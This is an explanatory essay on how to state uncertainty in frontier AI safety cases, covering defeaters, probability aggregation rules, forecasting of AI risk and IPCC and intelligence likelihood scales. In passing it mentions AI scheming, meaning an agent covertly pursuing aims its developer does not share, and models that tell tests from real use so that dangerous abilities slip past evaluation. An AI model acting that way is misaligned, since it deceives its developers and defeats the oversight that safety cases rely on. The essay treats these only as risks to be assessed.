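# Expressing uncertainty in frontier AI safety claims: calibrated language, probability ranges and qualitative grades

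## Safety claims and the different meanings of "confidence"

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Before releasing one, a developer has to judge whether it is safe enough, and some governments want to see the developer's reasons. The evidence is rarely conclusive, so whoever declares a system safe enough also has to state how sure they are. The most compact way to do this is to give a single probability. Assessors who find one number too precise can use words with published probability ranges, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. They can also give a lower and an upper probability, or attach a grade such as "low" or "moderate" to a claim or a risk. These forms suit different kinds of evidence, and much of the confusion about them starts with the different meanings of "confidence".

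### The parts of a safety case

Engineers in hazardous industries set out such judgments in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The method was first formalised in the UK, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building as later users. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works from a British defence standard that requires the argument to cover "a given application in a given environment". This limit matters because a model that is safe behind a company's filters and monitoring may be unsafe if anyone can download it.

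*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a model argument about cyberattacks and defines its parts. A claim is a statement about the world. The top claim, "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", is too broad to test, so the argument has to connect it to narrower ones. One way is to split a claim into parts (decomposition), for example that the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. Another is to replace a claim with a similar one that is easier to check (substitution), so that "The system is bad at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the system failed this set of vulnerability-finding tasks". The substitution is fair only if the tasks represent real conditions, and the template includes this requirement as a side-claim. The evidence at the bottom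 of the argument may be test results, expert opinion, development logs or mathematical proof.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might fail despite the evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a flaw in the evidence for the claim. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is good.

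Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would enable an unskilled person to carry out one specified cyberattack. It gives the model to volunteers with no hacking experience and records 200 serious attempts at the attack, all of which fail. The relevant probability is the chance that one serious attempt at this attack by an unskilled person using the model succeeds. The safety case then moves by substitution from "no test attempt succeeded" to "real attempts of this kind hardly ever succeed", with the side-claim that the tests represent real attackers. That side-claim may be false, because the volunteers may have given up after an afternoon, while a real attacker might have months, accomplices and a stronger motive. This possibility is an undercutting defeater because the conclusion may be wrong even though the 200 failures happened and were recorded accurately.

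### A probability in the claim and belief in the claim

The top claim about cyber risk is either true or false, and a decision-maker wants to know how likely it is to be true. Most writers on safety cases use "confidence" to mean a degree of belief, the probability that a person or team gives to a claim being true.

When a safety claim contains a probability, that probability is different from the confidence that the claim is true. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes two ways to use probability in a safety case, which can be combined. In an internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim. For example, the top claim in some nuclear safety cases gives the probability that a system fails when called upon, and the subclaims and evidence contain similar figures. In an external assessment, the claim is unconditional ("the system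 is correct"), and the assessors work out from outside the argument how strongly to believe it.

Barrett and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. Past records show that such predictions fail one time in twenty, so a careful listener gives this one a 95% chance of being right. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, and such a figure would still make sense if the forecast itself were a probability of sun.

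*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm, RobotCorp, that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots working beside people. The top safety claim in this example is that the agent has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The paper assigns half of the 1 in 10,000 limit, 1 in 20,000, to harm from human malice. It divides the other half equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims the firm does not share. These figures are all part of the claim, and how confident anyone should be in the claim is a separate question. The paper's list of open defeaters records that the target has no derivation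 and "no confidence assessment".

The omission is costly, as a short calculation by Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, makes plain. An expert has a degree of belief of 1 − x that a system's probability of failure on demand is below y. In the worst case compatible with that opinion, the failure probability sits right at y if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if the claim is false. The probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is then at most

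(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

If an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, the upper bound on the overall probability of failure is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 1.1%. That is eleven times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. The bound is harsh because it assumes that failure is certain if the claim is wrong, which few people would believe. Still, a decision-maker can learn very little from a claim of "1 in 1,000" without knowing how strongly to believe it.

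A developer can make a claim more credible by making it weaker. The 200 failed attempts give little support to the claim that fewer than 1 real attempt in 10,000 would succeed, but much more to the claim that fewer than 1 in 20 would. But when outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, they found no analysis of how much confidence its claims needed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) advises reviewers to ask for a confidence assessment of the top claim, or at least for the developer's view of which parts are weakest. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list how to quantify this confidence among the field's open problems in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*.

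### Three things called confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence in a claim as a subjective probability that the claim is true, so two competent teams can reach different figures from the same test results without either making an arithmetic error.

In the IPCC's system, climate scientists use "confidence" to mean how good the basis for a finding is, rated in words from "very low" to "very high". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to base the rating on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on the degree of agreement, and says that it "should not be interpreted probabilistically". The rating can be high even when the degree of belief is not. For example, the right degree of belief that a fair coin will land heads is 50%, and the basis for that figure could hardly be better.

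"Confidence" has another meaning in statistics. A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a procedure Jerzy Neyman introduced in the 1930s. If each of the 200 attempts succeeds independently with the same probability p, the probability that all 200 fail is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. At any higher success rate, 200 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 1.5%. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that when none of n patients has the side effect, the upper limit of the interval is 3/n. For the 200 attempts, 3/200 gives the same 1.5%.

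*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* defines the 95% as how often such intervals would contain the true value over very many studies, if every assumption behind them held. Any one interval either contains the value or misses it, so this interval does not by itself mean that the true success rate has a 95% chance of being below 1.5%. Calculating a probability for this particular success rate also requires a prior distribution, which sets out how plausible the various rates were before the tests.

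*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found that people often mistook confidence intervals for probability ranges. Training offers limited protection against this error. The name probably contributes to it, since "confident" in everyday use is close in meaning to belief and plausibility, as *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* points out.

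A developer who writes "we are 95% confident that the success rate is below 1.5%" leaves the reader to guess what "confident" means. If the sentence reports a confidence interval, the same test results would give the same figures whether the testers were unmotivated volunteers or determined criminals. If it reports a degree of belief, the team should already have allowed for how the testers differ from real attackers, and might well have arrived at 60% instead. A rater following the IPCC's guidance would give no percentage for confidence, and would notice that the claim rests on one line of evidence.

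### Defined words and accurate forecasts

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A forecaster who says "95%" many times and is right in about 95% of those cases is well calibrated at that level.

The IPCC's guidance also uses the phrase "calibrated language", but this means only that the words have defined meanings, so readers know what an assessor meant. "Very unlikely", for instance, stands for a probability of 0–10%. An assessor could call 100 events very unlikely and follow the definition every time, even if 30 of them happened. Readers need a record of outcomes to judge whether the assessor's probabilities were accurate.

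Such a record is hard to build for serious harms. If RobotCorp's true risk were 1 in 10,000 per three months, the company would have one harmful event every 2,500 years on average. Assessors can build a record on more common events, such as whether the next model will pass a given test, but skill at predicting these may not carry over to rare disasters.

### Chance, lack of knowledge and deep uncertainty

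Engineers distinguish chance variation (aleatoric uncertainty) from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Chance affects how many sensors will fail during a mission, while lack of knowledge can leave engineers unsure whether the evidence for some property of the system is conclusive. The 200 attempts involve both. If the true success rate were 1%, all 200 would still fail about 13% of the time by chance, and more attempts would soon reduce this uncertainty. Doubt about whether the testers resemble real attackers comes from lack of knowledge, and another 2,000 attempts by the same sort of people would not reduce it.

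Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the full list of outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk, draws on two older ideas about uncertainty. In 1921, Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Under John Kay and Mervyn King's "radical uncertainty", people cannot even think of all the events that matter.

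Frontier AI produces deep uncertainty partly because its abilities are hard to foresee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that developers can do little to explain how they arise. A safety case covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test. There is also little past experience to draw on.

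Attackers add a further difficulty because, unlike sensors, they adapt. If one person finds a working method and posts it online, thousands of attempts may succeed that would have failed the week before, and the success rate from the 200 tests no longer applies. Goemans and colleagues concede that for new kinds of attack it may be impossible to foresee the relevant scenarios, let alone test them. Bloomfield and colleagues reject the view, held by some, that probability has no place in security, and liken it to the old insistence among software experts that "reliability" was meaningless for programs. They have a point, since it is still possible to hold a degree of belief about an adaptive opponent, although it goes out of date faster.

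The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release. In the running example, both the model and the volunteers might behave differently outside the test. Developers cannot simply defer to expert consensus either, because AISI reports strong disagreement among researchers about how likely severe risks are and which safety methods work.

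Barrett and colleagues (2026) grade the depth of uncertainty by whether the system exists and whether anyone can observe and test it. Uncertainty is shallowest for a bounded system whose behaviour engineers can check directly. It is deepest for superintelligence, which has no predecessors and no mature theory, so assessors have only analogy and theoretical argument to go on. The model in the 200 attempts falls in between, because it exists and people can test it, but not in every setting or against every attacker. For the harder cases, Barrett and colleagues recommend decisions that let developers learn as they go, such as gradual deployment. For example, a developer worried about unskilled attackers could open the model to a small group first and watch what they try.

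## What a single probability says and what it leaves out

A single probability is the easiest statement of uncertainty for a developer to use when deciding whether to extend access to a model from a small group of users to everyone. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible before the tests, then after the 200 failed attempts, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence) gives a probability of 1 in 202, or about 0.5%, that the next attempt succeeds. This figure assumes that the volunteers are representative of real attackers.

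### The case for a single number

A developer can use a point probability to work out what a precaution is worth. Suppose it expects 1,000 serious attempts in the first year and $2 million of damage from each success. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the developer should expect about five successes and $10 million of damage. A safeguard that halves the success rate would save about $5 million, so it is worth buying for $4 million. If the chance is 0.1%, the same safeguard would save only $1 million, and the developer should spend the money elsewhere. "Unlikely" could describe either probability, so a developer given only that word couldn't work out whether to buy the safeguard.

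A developer can also compare a probability with a limit fixed in advance. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, as Barrett and colleagues note, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have done enough. They can set a target degree of belief and stop when they reach it. This helps most with lower-risk systems, since the most critical ones require maximum effort anyway.

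Probabilities from different sources also combine. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a formula from nuclear engineering to allow for the chance that a safety argument is wrong:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is the degree of belief that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose the developer is 70% sure that the volunteers represent real attackers, and thinks that if they don't, real attackers would succeed 5% of the time. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 5%, or 1.85%. This is nearly four times the 0.5% from the tests alone, and most of it comes from the possibility that the volunteers are unrepresentative.

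Anyone can score a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 2% scores 0.0004 if the event does not happen and 0.9604 if it does. Forecasters can expect the best average score when they state the probability they believe.

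Numbers also make a change of mind visible. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024) follows a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion came on 24 February. Over the same weeks, newspaper readers had to interpret headlines that Moscow "probably won't move" and President Biden's statement that an invasion was a "distinct possibility".

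### Carrying probabilities up a safety case

A safety case contains many claims, so a probability for the top claim has to come from degrees of belief in the claims beneath it. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of the cyber safety case template, using Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for building and checking such arguments. The main claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It had three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days of detection, and the system goes offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false. Each subclaim depends on its evidence and a side-claim, and one more side-claim covers the step from the subclaims to the main claim, making seven components in total.

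Assurance 2.0 offered two rules for combining degrees of belief in a claim's components. The product rule multiplies them, which assumes the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts (a 90% belief leaves a 10% doubt) and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives the worst case however the components depend on each other. With made-up beliefs of between 60% and 90%, the product rule gave about 17% for the whole claim, while the sum-of-doubts rule gave zero because the doubts added up to 150%.

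Barrett and colleagues also ran the calculation backwards, to find how sure a developer would have to be of each component to be 95% sure of the claim. If all seven beliefs are equal, the answer is about 99.3%, because

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952.

The sum-of-doubts rule gives nearly the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to just under 5%. It is hard to imagine anyone being 99.3% sure that monitoring will catch every new kind of cyberattack within a day. A full safety case would also have many more than seven components, and the product of fifty at 99.3% each is about 70%.

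The result depends on how the argument is structured, as the paper's caveats note. Both rules treat every component as necessary, so each additional uncertain claim lowers the figure, and a thorough safety case can end up with a lower figure than a sketchy one. The product rule also ignores dependence between subclaims. For example, monitoring and shutdown may rely on the same staff and budget, so the subclaims about them could hold or fail together. Several different arguments for the same claim might raise the figure, but Barrett and colleagues leave open whether practical methods can reach the very high degrees of belief that catastrophic harms would require.

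In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use. They wrote that the calculated belief always shrank from the subclaims to the top claim and hardly depended on what the argument was. In their new method, assessors first ask how the subclaims support the claim above them and then choose a rule that fits. The table applies the old and new rules to three subclaims believed at 90%, 85% and 80%.

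| How the subclaims support the claim | Rule | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, connections unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed and independent | Multiply the beliefs | 61% |
| Each step depends on the ones before | Multiply the beliefs, taking later ones as conditional (here 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average the beliefs | 85% |
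| One covers everything the others cover | Take the highest belief | 90% |
| Each checks the same claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of rule can matter far more than any of the three beliefs, and it is a judgment about the argument. If subclaims cover unequal shares of the risk, assessors weight the average by those shares. They then multiply the result by their belief in the side-claim, but this multiplication can be too cautious. In one of the report's examples, testing gives 95% belief that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined belief is 99.5%. But if the assessors are only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough, multiplying by that 90% lowers the combined belief to just under 90%. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, even though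 the automated analysis also supported the claim.

The new method does not improve the result for the fragment that Barrett and colleagues studied. Detection, revision and removal happen in sequence, and the later subclaims are worded on the assumption that the earlier steps worked. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that the product rule is exact in this case. It gives about 22% for the three subclaims, before accounting for any doubt about the last side-claim, and the 99.3% requirement still applies.

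### Counterexamples from NASA

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a probability only after an argument has passed two other checks. Assessors look for defeaters and either remove each one or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. They also confirm that the argument is logically sound, meaning that every claim follows from well-supported claims below it. Bloomfield and Rushby chose this order partly in response to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report on twelve ways of calculating confidence. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the techniques' worked examples, altered them, and found implausible results for nine of the twelve. The other three had no suitable example.

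One of the examples Graydon and Holloway altered was a safety argument covering 21 hazards. The technique initially rated the support for the main safety claim at 0.801 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced the good evidence on one hazard with evidence that mostly counted against safety. The rating fell to 0.765, and the technique still classed the argument as acceptable. When they relabelled nineteen of the other hazards as a single hazard, the rating fell to 0.079, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

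Another technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when assessors were 85% sure their list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, the technique still gave 86.4%, which is unreasonably high when the list is almost certainly incomplete.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such arguments would never reach the calculation in Assurance 2.0, because assessors would not accept a claim with strong evidence against it and the review would stop until somebody fixed the problem. Their rule for side-claims also gives sensible results in the second example. If belief in the rest of the argument is 90%, the rule gives 76.5% when assessors are 85% sure of the hazard list and 0.09% when they are 0.1% sure.

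Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about how assessors divide up the risk. Averaging beliefs of 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but if assessors split the first subclaim into ten and keep 95% for each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because a tenth of the evidence should justify less belief than the whole. That is true of a test campaign cut into ten parts, but less clearly true of a list of ways to misuse an AI model, which has no natural divisions.

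Their reply also doesn't answer the NASA report's main complaint, that nobody has shown these techniques to work. Graydon and Holloway wanted to know whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, whether different sound arguments about one system give similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples but no trials that test these questions. Until such trials exist, a calculated figure may be no more accurate than an expert's verbal judgment, yet people may trust it more. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers worried about how the shuttle's O-ring seals would perform in the cold.

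In the running example, the doubt about the volunteers is an unresolved defeater. Assurance 2.0 puts soundness first, so the claim about real attackers counts as unsupported and any probability attached to it is meaningless. This keeps decision-makers from relying on a meaningless number, but it leaves them with nothing to calculate with if they have to act before anyone can settle the doubt.

### How much evidence stands behind the number

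Even a well-founded point probability doesn't show how precisely the underlying rate is known. Suppose two teams each say that an attack of the specified kind has a 1% chance of success. The first team has little data and represents its uncertainty about the success rate with the probability distribution Beta(1,99). The second has much more data and uses Beta(100,9900). The mean of a Beta(a,b) distribution is a/(a + b), so both means are exactly 1%. But the first team is 95% confident that the success rate is between about 0.03% and 3.7%, while the second is 95% confident that it is between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

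Suppose each team now sees one attack succeed. Each success adds one to a and each failure adds one to b, so the first team's probability nearly doubles to 2/101, or about 1.98%, while the second team's barely changes, to 101/10,001, or about 1.01%. If the teams had instead seen 200 more failed attacks, the first team's probability would have dropped to 0.33% and the second's only to 0.98%.

The two teams also disagree about some risks before any new evidence arrives. The first team puts the chance that the next two attacks both succeed at about 1 in 5,000, and the second puts it at about 1 in 9,900. The first team's figure is higher because it gives more probability to high success rates, at which repeated successes are more likely. An estimate of 1% is therefore not enough for a decision-maker who worries about a run of successful attacks or is choosing between releasing the model and testing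 it further.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a probability from the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence can raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. Keynes was unsure how far weight should affect a decision.

A high probability can also depend very little on the latest test. In a software example whose figures Bloomfield and Rushby describe as "plucked from the air", assessors are about 98.5% sure that a program is correct before they test it. The program passes, and their belief rises to 99.5%. An incorrect program would have passed a third of the time, so crediting the 99.5% to the testing would be a serious mistake.

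The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many people care about this difference. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture when the prize is for red, and also when it is for black. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains both choices. The choice for red suggests that they think red has less than a 50% chance in that urn, and the choice for black suggests that they think the same of black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

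Bayesians who insist on precise probabilities see no need for anything beyond probability. On their view, a person with no reason to favour either colour should give each a 50% chance in both urns, and should be indifferent between the urns for a single bet. If every mixture seemed equally likely at first, then after someone draws a red ball and puts it back, the chance of red rises to 67% in the unknown urn but stays at 50% in the known one. A full distribution records both the probability and how readily new evidence would change it. Developers could report Beta(1,99) instead of 1%, which would capture everything in the example of the two teams.

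This is a good answer when people agree on where the distribution comes from, and they nearly do for the chance that another volunteer succeeds. After the 200 failures, someone who started from Beta(1,99) estimates that chance at 0.33%, and someone who started by treating all rates as equally plausible estimates it at 0.5%. Further tests would bring the two estimates closer together.

Any estimate of the success rate for real attackers depends on whether the volunteers are representative. Suppose one analyst is 90% sure that they are and thinks that real attackers would otherwise succeed 1% of the time, which gives 0.55% overall. Another analyst is only 40% sure and thinks that real attackers would otherwise succeed 20% of the time, which gives 12.2%. The second figure is 22 times the first, and the test results cannot settle who is right, because 200 failures by these volunteers are equally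 likely on both views. Each analyst could replace these guesses with a distribution, but its shape would be another guess with no agreed basis, and the data would not justify any particular weights for averaging the two analysts' figures. A precise Bayesian can fairly say that the developer must act on some view. The distribution then describes the view of the person who chose it, and a regulator who does not share that view has little reason to accept the figure.

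### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

These disagreements are widest over whether AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of that probability. In their view, a government owes the public an explanation when it restricts what people can do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, and nobody can explain these numbers. They do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they accept that forecasts may help companies with their own decisions.

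An insurer can justify an estimate of a driver's accident risk with records of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no comparable record, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that animal extinctions or the industrial revolution reveal much about losing control of a superintelligent machine. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one strike, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no equally good theory of technological progress and government.

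Estimates of AI risk that rest on personal judgment vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

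Past accuracy cannot show who is right about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, where these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she calls a one-in-a-million risk 1%. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster will score better would take around a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more harshly.

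If the floor is ε (here 0.01), the average gap in logarithmic score across all events is of order ε². Random variation in an average of N scores falls only as 1/√N, so detecting the gap takes N of order 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million. For the Brier score, the gap is of order ε³ and the required N is of order 1/ε⁶.

Scoring rules are based on the assumption that a forecaster has one probability in mind. A forecaster whose belief is a wide range does best by reporting its average, so the published number can depend mostly on a few extreme possibilities. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

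Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replies that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call for policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman reasonably asks by how much. She also thinks the headline figure matters less than identifying the events that would change it. In her example, one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both agree that an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day would be alarming. The first person gives this attack a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened, while the second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

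The example contains a mistake that supports her case. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk today of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the first person claims. If both people had said "very unlikely" and "more worried", nobody could have caught the inconsistency.

The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those questions. Hickman would use that track record to decide whose views on larger risks deserve attention. The two sides disagree about whether skill at forecasting milestones carries over to larger risks.

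Forecasting on ordinary questions about world events has improved greatly, largely because of AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is well within chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

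AI progress has been an exception. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematics problems, within the year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September. Events with a 5% probability should sometimes happen, but most of the forecasting errors have been underestimates. When Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The actual score was 94% by September.

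These misses are correlated. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and forecasters who guessed wrong about that were bound to be wrong on many questions at once. Todd corrected for it by the end of the year and did better afterwards, which is what scoring should lead to. Other forecasters were accurate from the start. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

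The record therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that skill at forecasting world events carries over to AI. It fits less well with their suspicion that forecasters exaggerate, although forecasters could underestimate what AI can do without underestimating the chance of catastrophe. The one clear miss in Epoch AI's review was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. A developer that has seen 200 attacks fail should be cautious about assuming that its next model would produce the same result.

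## Defined words for likelihood and confidence

An assessor who can't defend a single figure can give a range, for example by using a word with a published definition. The idea came out of a misunderstanding among intelligence analysts. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the office, took the phrase to mean about 65%. When he asked members of the Board of National Estimates how they read it, their answers ran from 20% to 80%, according to an account quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018).

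Kent (1964) illustrated the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* with an officer's briefing on aerial photographs. The officer reports an airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is a fact. He calls it "almost certainly" military, which is a judgment with rough odds. He then says it is "possible" the enemy will expand it into a strategic base, and his listeners can't tell how likely that is. Kent's remedy was a short list of phrases with odds attached. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about six points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about twelve. The CIA later wrote in an introduction to the essay that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

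Climate scientists met the same difficulty when they began writing assessments for governments. *Uncertainty* (O'Reilly, 2022) traces how the IPCC's practice developed. In the first report, only the working group on physical science used formal uncertainty language. The third report had common guidance, but each chapter team adapted it. For the fourth, each of the three working groups could choose its own method, and some authors gave confidence a numerical meaning, so that "high confidence" meant about 8 chances in 10. An outside review in 2010 recommended a common qualitative scale, and Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote their four-page guidance note the same year.

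The 2010 note is still in force. The IPCC kept its framework for the sixth report and seems not to have replaced it for the seventh, even though the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of the physical-science volume for August to October 2026. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a steering committee wrote for two workshops that February, cites the note as the source for confidence statements. One workshop was to consider whether systematic reviews could strengthen the treatment of uncertainty. A preprint, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, proposes an updated framework along these lines, because confidence ratings often rest on expert judgment that others could not replicate.

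### The likelihood scales

The IPCC's likelihood scale has seven standard terms. Authors may also use three extra ones, marked here with an asterisk, when they need them.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
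| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Mastrandrea and colleagues treat the boundaries as fuzzy, so an author need not worry about whether 65% counts as "likely". They reserve "about as likely as not" for a real estimate near the middle of the scale and forbid using it to express a lack of knowledge. They recommend giving a numerical range or a full probability distribution instead of a word when authors know enough to do so.

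Intelligence agencies have drawn up their own scales. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, sets out two interchangeable lists of terms in *ICD 203*, a directive on analytic standards. British analysts use a "probability yardstick" with approximate figures from the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

| US term | Probability | UK term | Probability |
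|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
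| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The same words mean different things on different scales. A US analyst would call a 15% chance "very unlikely" and a 3% chance "remote", while an IPCC author would call them "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Anyone who writes "very unlikely" in a safety case therefore has to name the scale.

The scales also differ in whether their ranges overlap. The IPCC's do, because all but one extend to 0% or 100%. An author who calls an event "unlikely" commits only to a probability of at most 33%, and could actually estimate it at one in a million. Overlap is useful when assessors disagree. The two analysts who disagreed about whether the volunteers represent real attackers put the chance of a successful attack at 0.55% and 12.2%. Both could sign a statement that success is "unlikely". On the British scale they would have to choose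 between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely", and no single US term covers both estimates either.

Because the ranges overlap, a reader cannot tell why the author stopped at "unlikely". The probability may be close to 33%, or it may be far lower and the team could not agree on how much lower. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, finds the same ambiguity at the upper end. High confidence that something is "likely" might mean that its probability is at least 66%, or that it is likely but not virtually certain.

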